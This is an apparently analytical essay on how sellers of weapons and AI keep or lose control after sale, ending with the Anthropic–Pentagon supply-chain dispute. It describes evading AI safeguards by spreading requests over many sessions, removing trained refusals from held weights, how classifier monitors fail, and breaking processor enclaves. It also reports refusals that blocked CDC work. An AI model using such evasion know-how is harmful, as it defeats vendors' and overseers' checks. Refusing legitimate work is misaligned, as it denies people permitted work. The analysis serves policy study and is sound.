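A buyer that cannot change the seller's software can sometimes replace it. Turkey did this with its oldest F-16s in a programme called Özgür ("free"). Turkish companies built and programmed a new mission computer, which connects the fighter's displays, sensors and weapons. Its software largely determines which weapons the aircraft can use, so Turkey can now add its own missiles without waiting for an American update.

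The programme also improved Turkey's bargaining position. In January 2024 the United States approved a possible $23 billion sale of 40 new F-16s and upgrade kits for 79 older ones. That November Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said the country no longer wanted the kits because its own industry could do the upgrades.

Turkey still wanted the 40 new aircraft, though. Its modernised F-16s and the prototypes of its own stealth fighter, the KAAN, still fly on engines of American design. In September 2025 Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan complained that the US Congress had yet to approve the KAAN's engines. Turkey's new computer freed it from one American control after years of work, but it is still subject to American control over engines.

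### Broken locks, boasts and silence

DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and its software has long kept them from flying in some places, such as around airports. In March 2022 Ukraine asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its products. DJI offered to block flights over all of Ukraine but warned that this would also ground Ukrainian users' drones and would not be foolproof. The next month it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine.

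The Russian and Ukrainian armies kept buying DJI drones through resellers, and programmers on both sides circulated altered software that removed the limits on where and how high the drones could fly. The Russian army now uses the drones routinely. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a widely used Russian targeting application that runs on DJI drone controllers and passes coordinates to artillery. The location limits had been good enough for hobbyists, who mostly had no reason to remove them, but they did not stop two armies at war.

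A buyer who uses unofficial software to get around a seller's controls may have to trust code from an unknown author. Russian troops relied on AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to share positions and mark targets. In early 2025, a doctored copy spread through unofficial channels and secretly sent its users' locations, contacts and files to someone else, according to CSIS.

The Dutch state secretary claimed that one could jailbreak an F-35, but unlike with the altered drones, nobody is known to have done it. He made the claim on a podcast and introduced it as "something I should never say". Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, writes that he appears to have given no details and may have been speaking figuratively. Trevithick adds that cracking the software could prompt the United States to stop supplying spare parts. A successful jailbreak might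 therefore ground the aircraft sooner.

No one is publicly known to have defeated a permissive action link, the coded lock on American nuclear weapons, or the alterations that keep the HIMARS launchers the United States sent to Ukraine from firing longer-range missiles. This is weak evidence that either control would survive a determined attempt. As far as anyone knows, an ally's engineers have never had months alone with one of the nuclear weapons, because American troops guard them. Ukraine is not known to have had a longer-range missile to try in its launchers before the United States supplied some in 2023.

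The public record probably omits some cases in which buyers defeated sellers' controls and includes some that never happened. A buyer who has defeated a control does not want the seller to fix the weakness, and the seller does not want other customers to hear of it, so both are likely to stay silent. Politicians and arms makers, however, gain something from hinting that they could escape a seller's controls, whether or not they can.

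### Ukraine looks for another network

On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones that used Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Western media cited sources who said the Trump administration, then in a dispute with President Zelensky, was behind the limits, but it was unclear how the administration made the decisions.

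Using figures from an open-source monitoring project, Kuragina reports that recorded Ukrainian hits on Russian equipment fell 71% below the previous month's average on the first day of the restrictions. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. A single day's count is noisy, but the fall was large and operators described the same problem. The restrictions ended on 24 October. On 12 November Zelensky announced that they were back along the whole front line and in occupied territory.

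Ukrainian units repeatedly tested how fast a drone could fly before it lost its connection and adjusted their tactics accordingly, but slower drones are easier to shoot down.

Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of missiles and drones, said by the end of October that it had found ways to hit distant targets without SpaceX's services, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Fire Point finds Starlink alternative for strikes inside Russia*. Its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, later described a temporary workaround for the Starshield limits that gave at most 20% of the system's capability, and said Ukrainian forces had already used it in October. Куницына (2026), in *На Украине заявили, что научились обходить ограничения на использование Starlink*, relayed these remarks for the Russian state outlet Vesti from an interview with the American site Breaking Defense. Terekh gave no details, and her company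 sells weapons, so it has an interest in the claim. But the claim is modest, and Fire Point was still asking the United States for wider access to Starshield, which suggests that its substitute was much worse.

Altman (2026) reported in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* that the company was reconsidering its dependence on Starlink, but that every alternative had "massive drawbacks". Kuragina says an independent satellite network would take years to build. She thinks the most realistic course is to combine several kinds of communication with drones that can operate autonomously.

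That last option should worry anyone who wants to keep humans in control of weapons. A seller that restricts communications gives the buyer a reason to use drones that choose their own targets without a connection. Russia has probably already used such a drone, the V2U, in combat. CSIS reports that Ukrainian technicians who examined the V2U found no equipment through which an operator could control it. Electronic jamming, which also disrupts communications, was a major reason Russia moved in this direction.

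### Models that anyone can download

In the Defense One article *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, Tucker (2026) reports that Russia is using American-built AI for attack drones, cyberattacks and fake news, and that the Trump administration has not acted on AI companies' warnings. If a company has published its model's weights, a foreign military can download the model and run it on its own machines, without having to buy or smuggle it.

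According to CSIS, Russian developers adapt Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models and the Chinese model Qwen for military use and install them on closed networks. This saves Russia the expense of training large models from scratch.

The evidence is better for this development work than for use in battle. Russian specialists rate their military text-analysis AI at levels 1 to 3 out of 9 for technical readiness, which means early research. CSIS found no certified system of that kind in service. But Asia Times says developers have adapted Llama and Mistral to process intelligence reports for Svod, Russia's new battlefield information system. They may have done so in trials, but CSIS's findings make routine use seem unlikely so far.

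Image recognition is much further along. According to Asia Times, Svod identifies targets in drone footage with YOLO, an openly available program for detecting objects. Joseph Redmon, the American researcher who created the original version, announced in 2020 that he had stopped working on computer vision, partly because of its military applications. By then his program was public, so his decision did not stop others from copying and improving it.

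The best-documented case of a military institution adapting an American language model comes from China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. They described it in a published paper as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters could not establish how capable it was, and the paper is not evidence that any unit used it.

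Meta's licence for Llama was a contract of a sort with the researchers, and it prohibited military use. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it could not identify who was running its model or stop them. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American defence and security agencies use Llama. Until then, the ban had probably restrained the US armed forces more than China's, because US military lawyers check licence terms.

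### Banned accounts

A company that hosts its own model has a better chance of noticing users who try to evade its controls. Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work or related intelligence and purchasing: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. They hid what they were doing, partly by spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic blocked some of their requests and eventually banned the accounts it could link to them.

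One of the Chinese users built software that ranked radars, missile sites and command posts for attack, and at one point switched its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data linked this user to the same military academy as the ChatBIT researchers. The software was also connected to a separate model running on an internal network, so the user could still use AI without Claude.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. A test launch apparently failed, and the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

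Anthropic thinks the Russians who tried to build an autonomous drone swarm were a small freelance team rather than a state group, and it could not verify their claims of government funding.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave biology researchers, including some at military institutions, covert access to Anthropic's models from countries the company does not serve. The operator regained access within days. The platform had already arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude refused, so its customers could change supplier without noticing.

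These are the company's own accounts, and they cover only the misuse it caught. They still show an advantage of hosting, because the company could catch some misuse itself, while Meta learned what the Chinese military researchers had done with Llama when the researchers published their work. The potential harm from misuse is also growing. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving a drone or a missile's software (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

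### How much time a control buys

Buyers have more often escaped a control by finding or building a substitute than by breaking it. Iran found other sources of parts, Turkey wrote new software, and Russia launched its own satellites. Each had to accept an inferior substitute for a time or spend heavily on one as good. The altered drones are the main exception, since DJI had placed its limits on a cheap product that millions of people could take apart.

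Delaying a buyer can be very useful to a seller. If a war will be decided within months, a buyer who needs years to build its own satellite network will not escape the seller's control in time. The same delay achieves little against a government that is planning for decades, and trying to impose it may persuade that government to start building its own technology. Turkey and Russia will both need American technology less the next time an American official or company wants to cut them off.

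The length of the delay depends mostly on what the buyer has to replace. Replacing engines or satellites takes factories, skilled workers and years of testing. A banned AI user needs a new account or another company's model, which may take only days to get. A military that has built an AI model into its operations would need longer, as the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude suggests. But it can start from a model that is already public, so the vendor's leverage depends largely on how much better its model is than the best one available for download.

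## What an AI vendor can control once a military has the model

A vendor whose model is clearly better than the free ones has some say in how it delivers that model to a military. It has seven main controls, most of which work only while it runs some of the software or hardware. Its control therefore shrinks as the model moves from the vendor's servers to a government cloud, then to an isolated network, and finally to a device in the field.

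| Control | Reach | Visibility | Selectivity | Durability | Status in military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Wherever the weights go | None | Depends on the wording of a request, not its purpose | Weak once the customer can retrain the model | Deployed |
| Classifier | Wherever it runs alongside the model | Only if the vendor receives the alarms | Same weakness, plus false alarms | Good if the vendor runs it | Deployed, according to OpenAI |
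| Usage logs | Wherever the vendor can read them | Good for text, poor for consequences | Can reveal a use but not prevent it | The customer can withhold them | Deployed, but Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's risk scores |
| Account suspension | Systems the vendor hosts | None | One account or service at a time | Lasts until the customer finds another model | Common commercially |
| Withheld new versions | Only when the customer wants an upgrade | None | Poor: affects every use | Grows as the old model falls behind | Available to any vendor |
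| Vendor staff on site | Wherever the customer admits them | Good within the room | As good as their judgement | The customer can send them away | In OpenAI's contract |
| Encrypted weights and locked hardware | Customer's own machines | None | Only as fine as the software it protects | Doubtful against a state that owns the machine | Google sells a connected version; only proposed for isolated military networks |

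### On the vendor's own servers

A vendor that hosts its model can combine several controls. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. A host can also keep logs and suspend accounts.

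A model usually decides whether to refuse based on the current conversation, but vendor staff can use logs to spot a forbidden project spread over many harmless-looking sessions. They can then suspend the account within minutes. If a whole headquarters shares one account, suspending it cuts off everyone, though the vendor can disable particular services instead, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

None of this shows the vendor what happens after the model answers. A log may record that an analyst asked the model to rank ten buildings by military importance, but not whether aircraft then bombed any of them.

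Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as they did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, because the agency was using the general commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The agency studies dangerous diseases, so it has to ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous member of the public. The district court found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that it was unhappy with how the company fixed the problem.

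The agency's case is therefore evidence that a safeguard fit a customer poorly, which a vendor can correct if it has time. A military unit in combat might not be able to wait. The D.C. Circuit gave such refusals more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noting that Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks requested by government users "on more than one occasion".

### Why most alarms would be false

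Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if forbidden prompts are rare. Suppose a military sends a model 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 10 are forbidden, and the classifier catches 99% of forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones. Each day it would flag about 10 forbidden prompts and about 1,000 permitted ones.

- Forbidden prompts caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
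- Permitted prompts flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 = about 1%

If the classifier blocks every prompt it flags, about 1,000 legitimate requests fail each day, and some of them may be urgent. If people review the flagged prompts instead, at five minutes each, the work takes about 84 hours a day, or ten to eleven full-time reviewers. On a classified system, they would all need security clearances. Unless the system holds each flagged prompt until someone has reviewed it, the model will still answer the forbidden ones.

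A second check on flagged prompts would help. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. Reviewers then get about nine true alarms and ten false ones each day, which one person could review in a morning. The system now misses about one forbidden prompt a day. The example also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both are likely to misclassify an ambiguous prompt.

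The hardest part may be deciding which uses count as forbidden. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that, by a simple definition, any mass data collection someone asks an AI to look at is mass surveillance. A classifier using that definition would flag much ordinary intelligence work. A narrower definition would probably depend on who the people in the data are and what legal authority the analyst has, and the prompt may not include either.

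### Claude Gov in a government cloud

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. It has a few of the commercial model's protections, but Anthropic cannot operate them. A limited monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score. The district court found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the program cannot block a prompt or affect the model's behaviour. The scores could still help a government official looking for misuse.

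Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but kept the two prohibitions that led to the dispute.

Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. His answer is believable because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

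The same article cites a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command had used Claude to identify targets in Iran despite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on Anthropic. The model therefore kept working during a bitter dispute between the company and the Pentagon. This doesn't prove that Anthropic couldn't cut off the military's access, because the company didn't want to and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The district court's finding that Anthropic had no way to cut off access is stronger evidence, and the government did not rebut that finding.

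Anthropic still influences Claude Gov through training. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has made Claude unable to help with certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a set of broad principles. But Anthropic was already retraining Claude Gov to accept tasks that Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*.

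The two courts therefore described different controls. The California court found that the ban on autonomous warfare was only a promise in a contract. The Washington court stressed that the model's weights also contain trained refusals. A customer cannot be sure in advance which requests will trigger them.

### OpenAI's safety software and Google's filters

OpenAI says it kept the technical controls that Anthropic lacks. In its February 2026 account of its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI wrote that it retains "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the protections around the model. It says that running its own classifiers lets it independently verify that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines. If the system works as described, it passes the tests of reach and visibility, even on a military's classified networks.

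But the public has few ways to check this. A University of Oxford commentary pointed out that the scope of the safeguards is uncertain because neither side has released the full contract. The Intercept obtained an amended version through a lawsuit, but the government had blacked out the entire section called "System Oversight". The papers released on Google's and xAI's deals have no such section, though this difference may mean nothing because The Intercept was still waiting for documents about those companies' classified work.

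OpenAI also doesn't say whether its classifiers can block a Pentagon prompt or only report it. A report would help OpenAI decide whether to end the contract, but it would not stop the Pentagon from using the model that way.

Some of the contract's limits would be hard for any classifier to apply. A clause added in March 2026 bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A classifier can detect an American name or address in a prompt, but not whether the surveillance is intentional. An analyst checking a list of hostages might type nearly the same request as one tracking a list of protesters.

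OpenAI's control may also vary between systems. Urwin (2026), in *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, mentions a separate OpenAI contract that gives US defence agencies access to its models through Amazon Web Services. If Amazon's rule against sharing customers' queries with model makers covers these sales, OpenAI would see less than it does under its direct agreement.

Google reportedly gave up much more control. In April 2026 it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which cited the technology news site The Information. Google has confirmed the agreement exists but not discussed its details. According to ClearanceJobs, the agreement states that Google's system is not meant for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home, and "should not be used" for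 either, unless people oversee and control it appropriately.

Under those terms, Google would still supply the filters, but the customer could have them loosened. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that the company "can't veto usage". A military does need a quick way to fix a filter that blocks legitimate work. But if Google has to agree to every request, the filter only protects against misuse that the government itself wants to stop, such as misuse by an employee acting alone.

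It is also unclear whether Google can see how the military uses its models. A spokesperson told Reuters that Google was providing access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot see how they are used on a classified network. Both statements could be true, because a company can own servers without having permission to read what passes through them.

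### A model with "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests. A contract document that the government released to The Intercept describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates OpenAI accepted that version of the contract.

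OpenAI says it rejected this wording. According to the company, the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and the final contract leaves the phrase out. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation, and then said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

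The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply them. OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon now supports it. But neither has published the correct text, and the government blacked out everything under the same heading in the contract for classified networks.

A military might understandably ask for a model that refuses fewer requests. When The Intercept asked the public version of ChatGPT to help prioritise drone strikes, the model declined. Ranking targets is a routine part of a military planner's job, so a model that won't discuss it is of little use to a planner.

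Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably means a model with few or no safeguards. Her concern is reasonable, but a vendor could also train a model to refuse very little and use separate classifiers to detect a few forbidden uses. The model itself would be more predictable for the military, and the vendor could correct a classifier without training a new model. This would protect the red lines only if the vendor kept control of the classifiers.

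### Does keeping a model in the cloud keep it out of weapons?

OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot use its models to power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device and the agreement allows only cloud deployment. This is partly right, since a drone that has to keep choosing targets while the enemy jams its radio, such as Russia's V2U, needs a model on board.

But a weapon can act autonomously without carrying the model that directs it. The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could identify a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a strike. A model in a data centre could do all of this by sending commands to a weapon hundreds of kilometres away. A person would have to approve the strike only if the military had designed the system to require it.

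Anthropic considered the same arrangement in its own negotiations and rejected it. It reasoned that the boundary between the cloud and the device was "less a wall and more of a gradient", according to an account in *The Atlantic* relayed by Hvylya's *A gradient not a wall*. Anthropic had an interest in this argument because it wanted a ban in the contract. But the technical point is sound, since armies already fly drones and direct artillery over satellite links.

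A weapon that depends on the cloud fails when the connection drops, as Ukraine's drones did when they lost Starlink, and a distant model may respond too slowly for the last seconds of an interception. These problems matter much less for a drone that circles for hours or a launcher connected by cable. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomy followed a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Some parts of such a system would be on the ground with good connections, and others would be in orbit.

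OpenAI's contract forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause doesn't apply where none of those requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, although OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed.

The main benefit of cloud delivery is that requests pass through software OpenAI says it runs, so the company might notice a pattern. Thousands of targeting requests arriving at machine speed would look different from a staff officer's questions. But a single request to rank vehicles by threat looks the same whether the answer goes to a person or straight to a missile launcher. Cloud-only delivery therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical and others easier to detect, but does not rule them out.

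### Staff on site and the next version

A vendor's engineers could notice some of what a classifier misses, such as where the model's answers go. OpenAI's amended contract allows the Pentagon to send the company's engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US operations around the world. An engineer who connects a model to a targeting system would know whether a human approves each strike.

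But the contract assigns these engineers to help the military install and use the system, not to police it. OpenAI also promises to keep safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop", without saying what they may inspect or whether they can halt anything. Secrecy rules would limit what either group could tell colleagues without clearance. Staff who work beside a customer every day may also hesitate to report it, as US embassy officials did when equipment was badly stored. Staff on site are therefore probably good at spotting misunderstandings but less reliable against a commander who wants to hide something.

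A vendor also controls whether a military receives future models. According to the district court, Anthropic cannot patch Claude as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one after the cloud companies and the Pentagon have tested it. Withholding the new model therefore has little effect until a rival's model makes the old one look outdated.

A vendor can change a military's model much more by supplying a new version than by withholding one. It could train the next model to refuse a use that the current one accepts. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no kill switch, and the court replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges were right that a customer who wants better models has to keep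 accepting new training from the vendor.

The customer can protect itself by testing. The Pentagon gives each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work and compares its answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests should reveal a broad new refusal, such as a refusal to discuss targets, but they are much less likely to reveal a change that appears only in rare circumstances. Government lawyers emphasised this difficulty in July 2026, describing AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The difficulty applies equally to models from companies that accept every lawful use.

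If the Pentagon finds an unwelcome change in a new version of the model, it can reject that version and keep the old one. The customer can therefore refuse a restriction that the vendor trains in openly. Hiding the restriction would be sabotage, and would probably end the vendor's military business if anyone found it.

### When the customer holds the weights

On an isolated network, the customer controls the machines, so it can switch off any classifier the vendor supplied and keep the logs to itself. Trained refusals still work at first, but research over several years has found that the holder of the weights can remove them with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into training the model. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a customer adapts the model to harmless work.

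Researchers have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove, with limited success. Several protections looked strong in their inventors' tests but failed when other researchers varied the attack slightly. A military would have at least as much skill and patience as those researchers.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than training a model to refuse questions about it, because a model that refuses may still contain the information. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models they had trained without text about biological threats withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with earlier protections. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

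Those models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The second weakness matters a great deal for militaries because they have large classified archives.

Filtering also works for only some prohibitions. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is fairly specialised, so a vendor can leave it out and still sell a useful model. Mass surveillance mostly requires skills that every office customer wants, such as reading, sorting and matching records, and choosing targets requires similarly general skills. A vendor cannot filter these out without ruining the product, so filtering, the most durable safeguard available, does little to prevent the two uses that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

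No military is publicly known to have removed the refusals from a leading model it bought. The US government may rarely need to, since it can ask the vendor for a model that refuses less or choose a vendor that agrees to adjust its filters. A foreign buyer with less influence over the vendor would have more reason to remove refusals itself.

### Locks in the hardware

A vendor could keep some control over weights on a customer's machine by encrypting them so that they can be decrypted only in a protected area inside the processor. To get the key, the processor sends a key server a signed report of the software it is running. The server releases the key only if that software is on an approved list. The customer can then use the model but, if the protection works, cannot copy the weights, retrain them or remove the vendor's classifier.

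Google's connected server for commercial customers already protects a model in a similar way. An isolated military network would need its own key server, and whoever ran that server would control the keys. On a classified network, the military would normally run it, in which case the lock would protect the weights from thieves and rogue employees but not from the government.

The vendor could instead issue a licence that expires after, say, six months. The model would then stop working on a known date unless the vendor renewed the licence, even in the middle of a war. Few armed forces would accept that. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that the judges who ruled for the Pentagon called the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations "deeply sobering".

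Current locks may also fail against an owner who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company broke the security of protected areas in recent Intel and AMD processors, and undermined Nvidia's equivalent, with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which a military has in its own data centre. Better chips could make such attacks harder, but they would have to withstand government laboratories as well as university ones.

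In August 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly opposed building kill switches into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit the switches. Justin Bronk of RUSI made a similar argument about the F-35.

Militaries may accept hardware locks most readily on devices in the field, because they and the vendor both want to keep a captured drone's model from the enemy. American generals came to accept coded locks on nuclear weapons for a similar reason. But a lock against capture works just as well if the military holds the key, so it could protect the model without giving the vendor any say over how it uses the drone.

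## Whether a vendor's restriction is a security risk: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had no way to switch off or alter a copy of Claude that the Pentagon was already running, but in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts reviewed that decision under different statutes and reached opposite results. Both had to consider whether a supplier that openly restricts its product endangers the customer in the same way as one that secretly tampers with it.

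### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not identified the policy as a security problem.

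The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That objection might disappear as models improve. His objection to mass surveillance would last longer, because he thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

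On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A vendor that signs this clause gives up its own usage limits and relies on the law to restrain the Pentagon. Where the law clearly prohibits a use, the vendor gives up little, since it could not authorise that use anyway. The clause matters most where the law is silent or lets the Pentagon write its own rules, and Anthropic believed this was partly true of domestic surveillance.

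Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. One was a meeting on 4 December at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to one of their two restrictions if the Pentagon called them in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". A commander would have good reason to dislike a rule that required calling a company during an operation.

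The other incident followed the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and media reports said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about its technology's role in the raid. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

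Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

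These threats seem to contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. The California court later cited the contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. But a customer can reasonably worry more about a supplier's control over a product when it badly needs that product. The contradiction is stronger evidence that the Pentagon wanted the restrictions removed and was choosing among ways to pressure Anthropic.

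### The break

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that depended on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

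This last order went much further than removing Claude from military systems. A company that made boots for the army would have had to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to issue the order. By then, more than a hundred of Anthropic's corporate customers had asked the company about the government's measures, and a partner working for the Food and Drug Administration had switched to another model.

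The Pentagon completed the paperwork for Anthropic's designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, before Anthropic had contested anything in court, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave units 180 days to remove the company's products.

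The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break, and Google reached one in April. The agreements with eight companies for its classified networks followed on 1 May, nine weeks after the deadline. Hegseth's memorandum required the lawful-use clause in such contracts. The speed of these deals supports Hegseth's point that he had other vendors, and it weakens the argument that Anthropic had enough leverage to dictate how the United States fought.

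### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and their differences explain much of the split between the courts. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also covers civilian agencies.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
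|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared act | Sabotage, malicious functions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Feared result | Someone can surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | Someone can surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
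| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Notice to the supplier | Not spelled out, but Congress must receive the reasons | Before the decision, unless national security makes it urgent |
| Reviewing court in this dispute | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |
| Outcome | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

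Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither lets the Pentagon alone ban a supplier from the whole government. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explained that the 2018 Act could support a government-wide ban only if the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence also issued orders.

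### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She noted in her order that the government had never before designated a domestic company (Northern District of California, 2026). Her final ruling in August favoured Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin first considered the danger alleged in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic presented evidence that this was impossible, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect.

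The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic because the company might secretly change a future model before delivering it. Lin replied that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic stood out for having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She concluded that Congress had aimed section 3252 at "covert acts or hacks", and that stubbornness about contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

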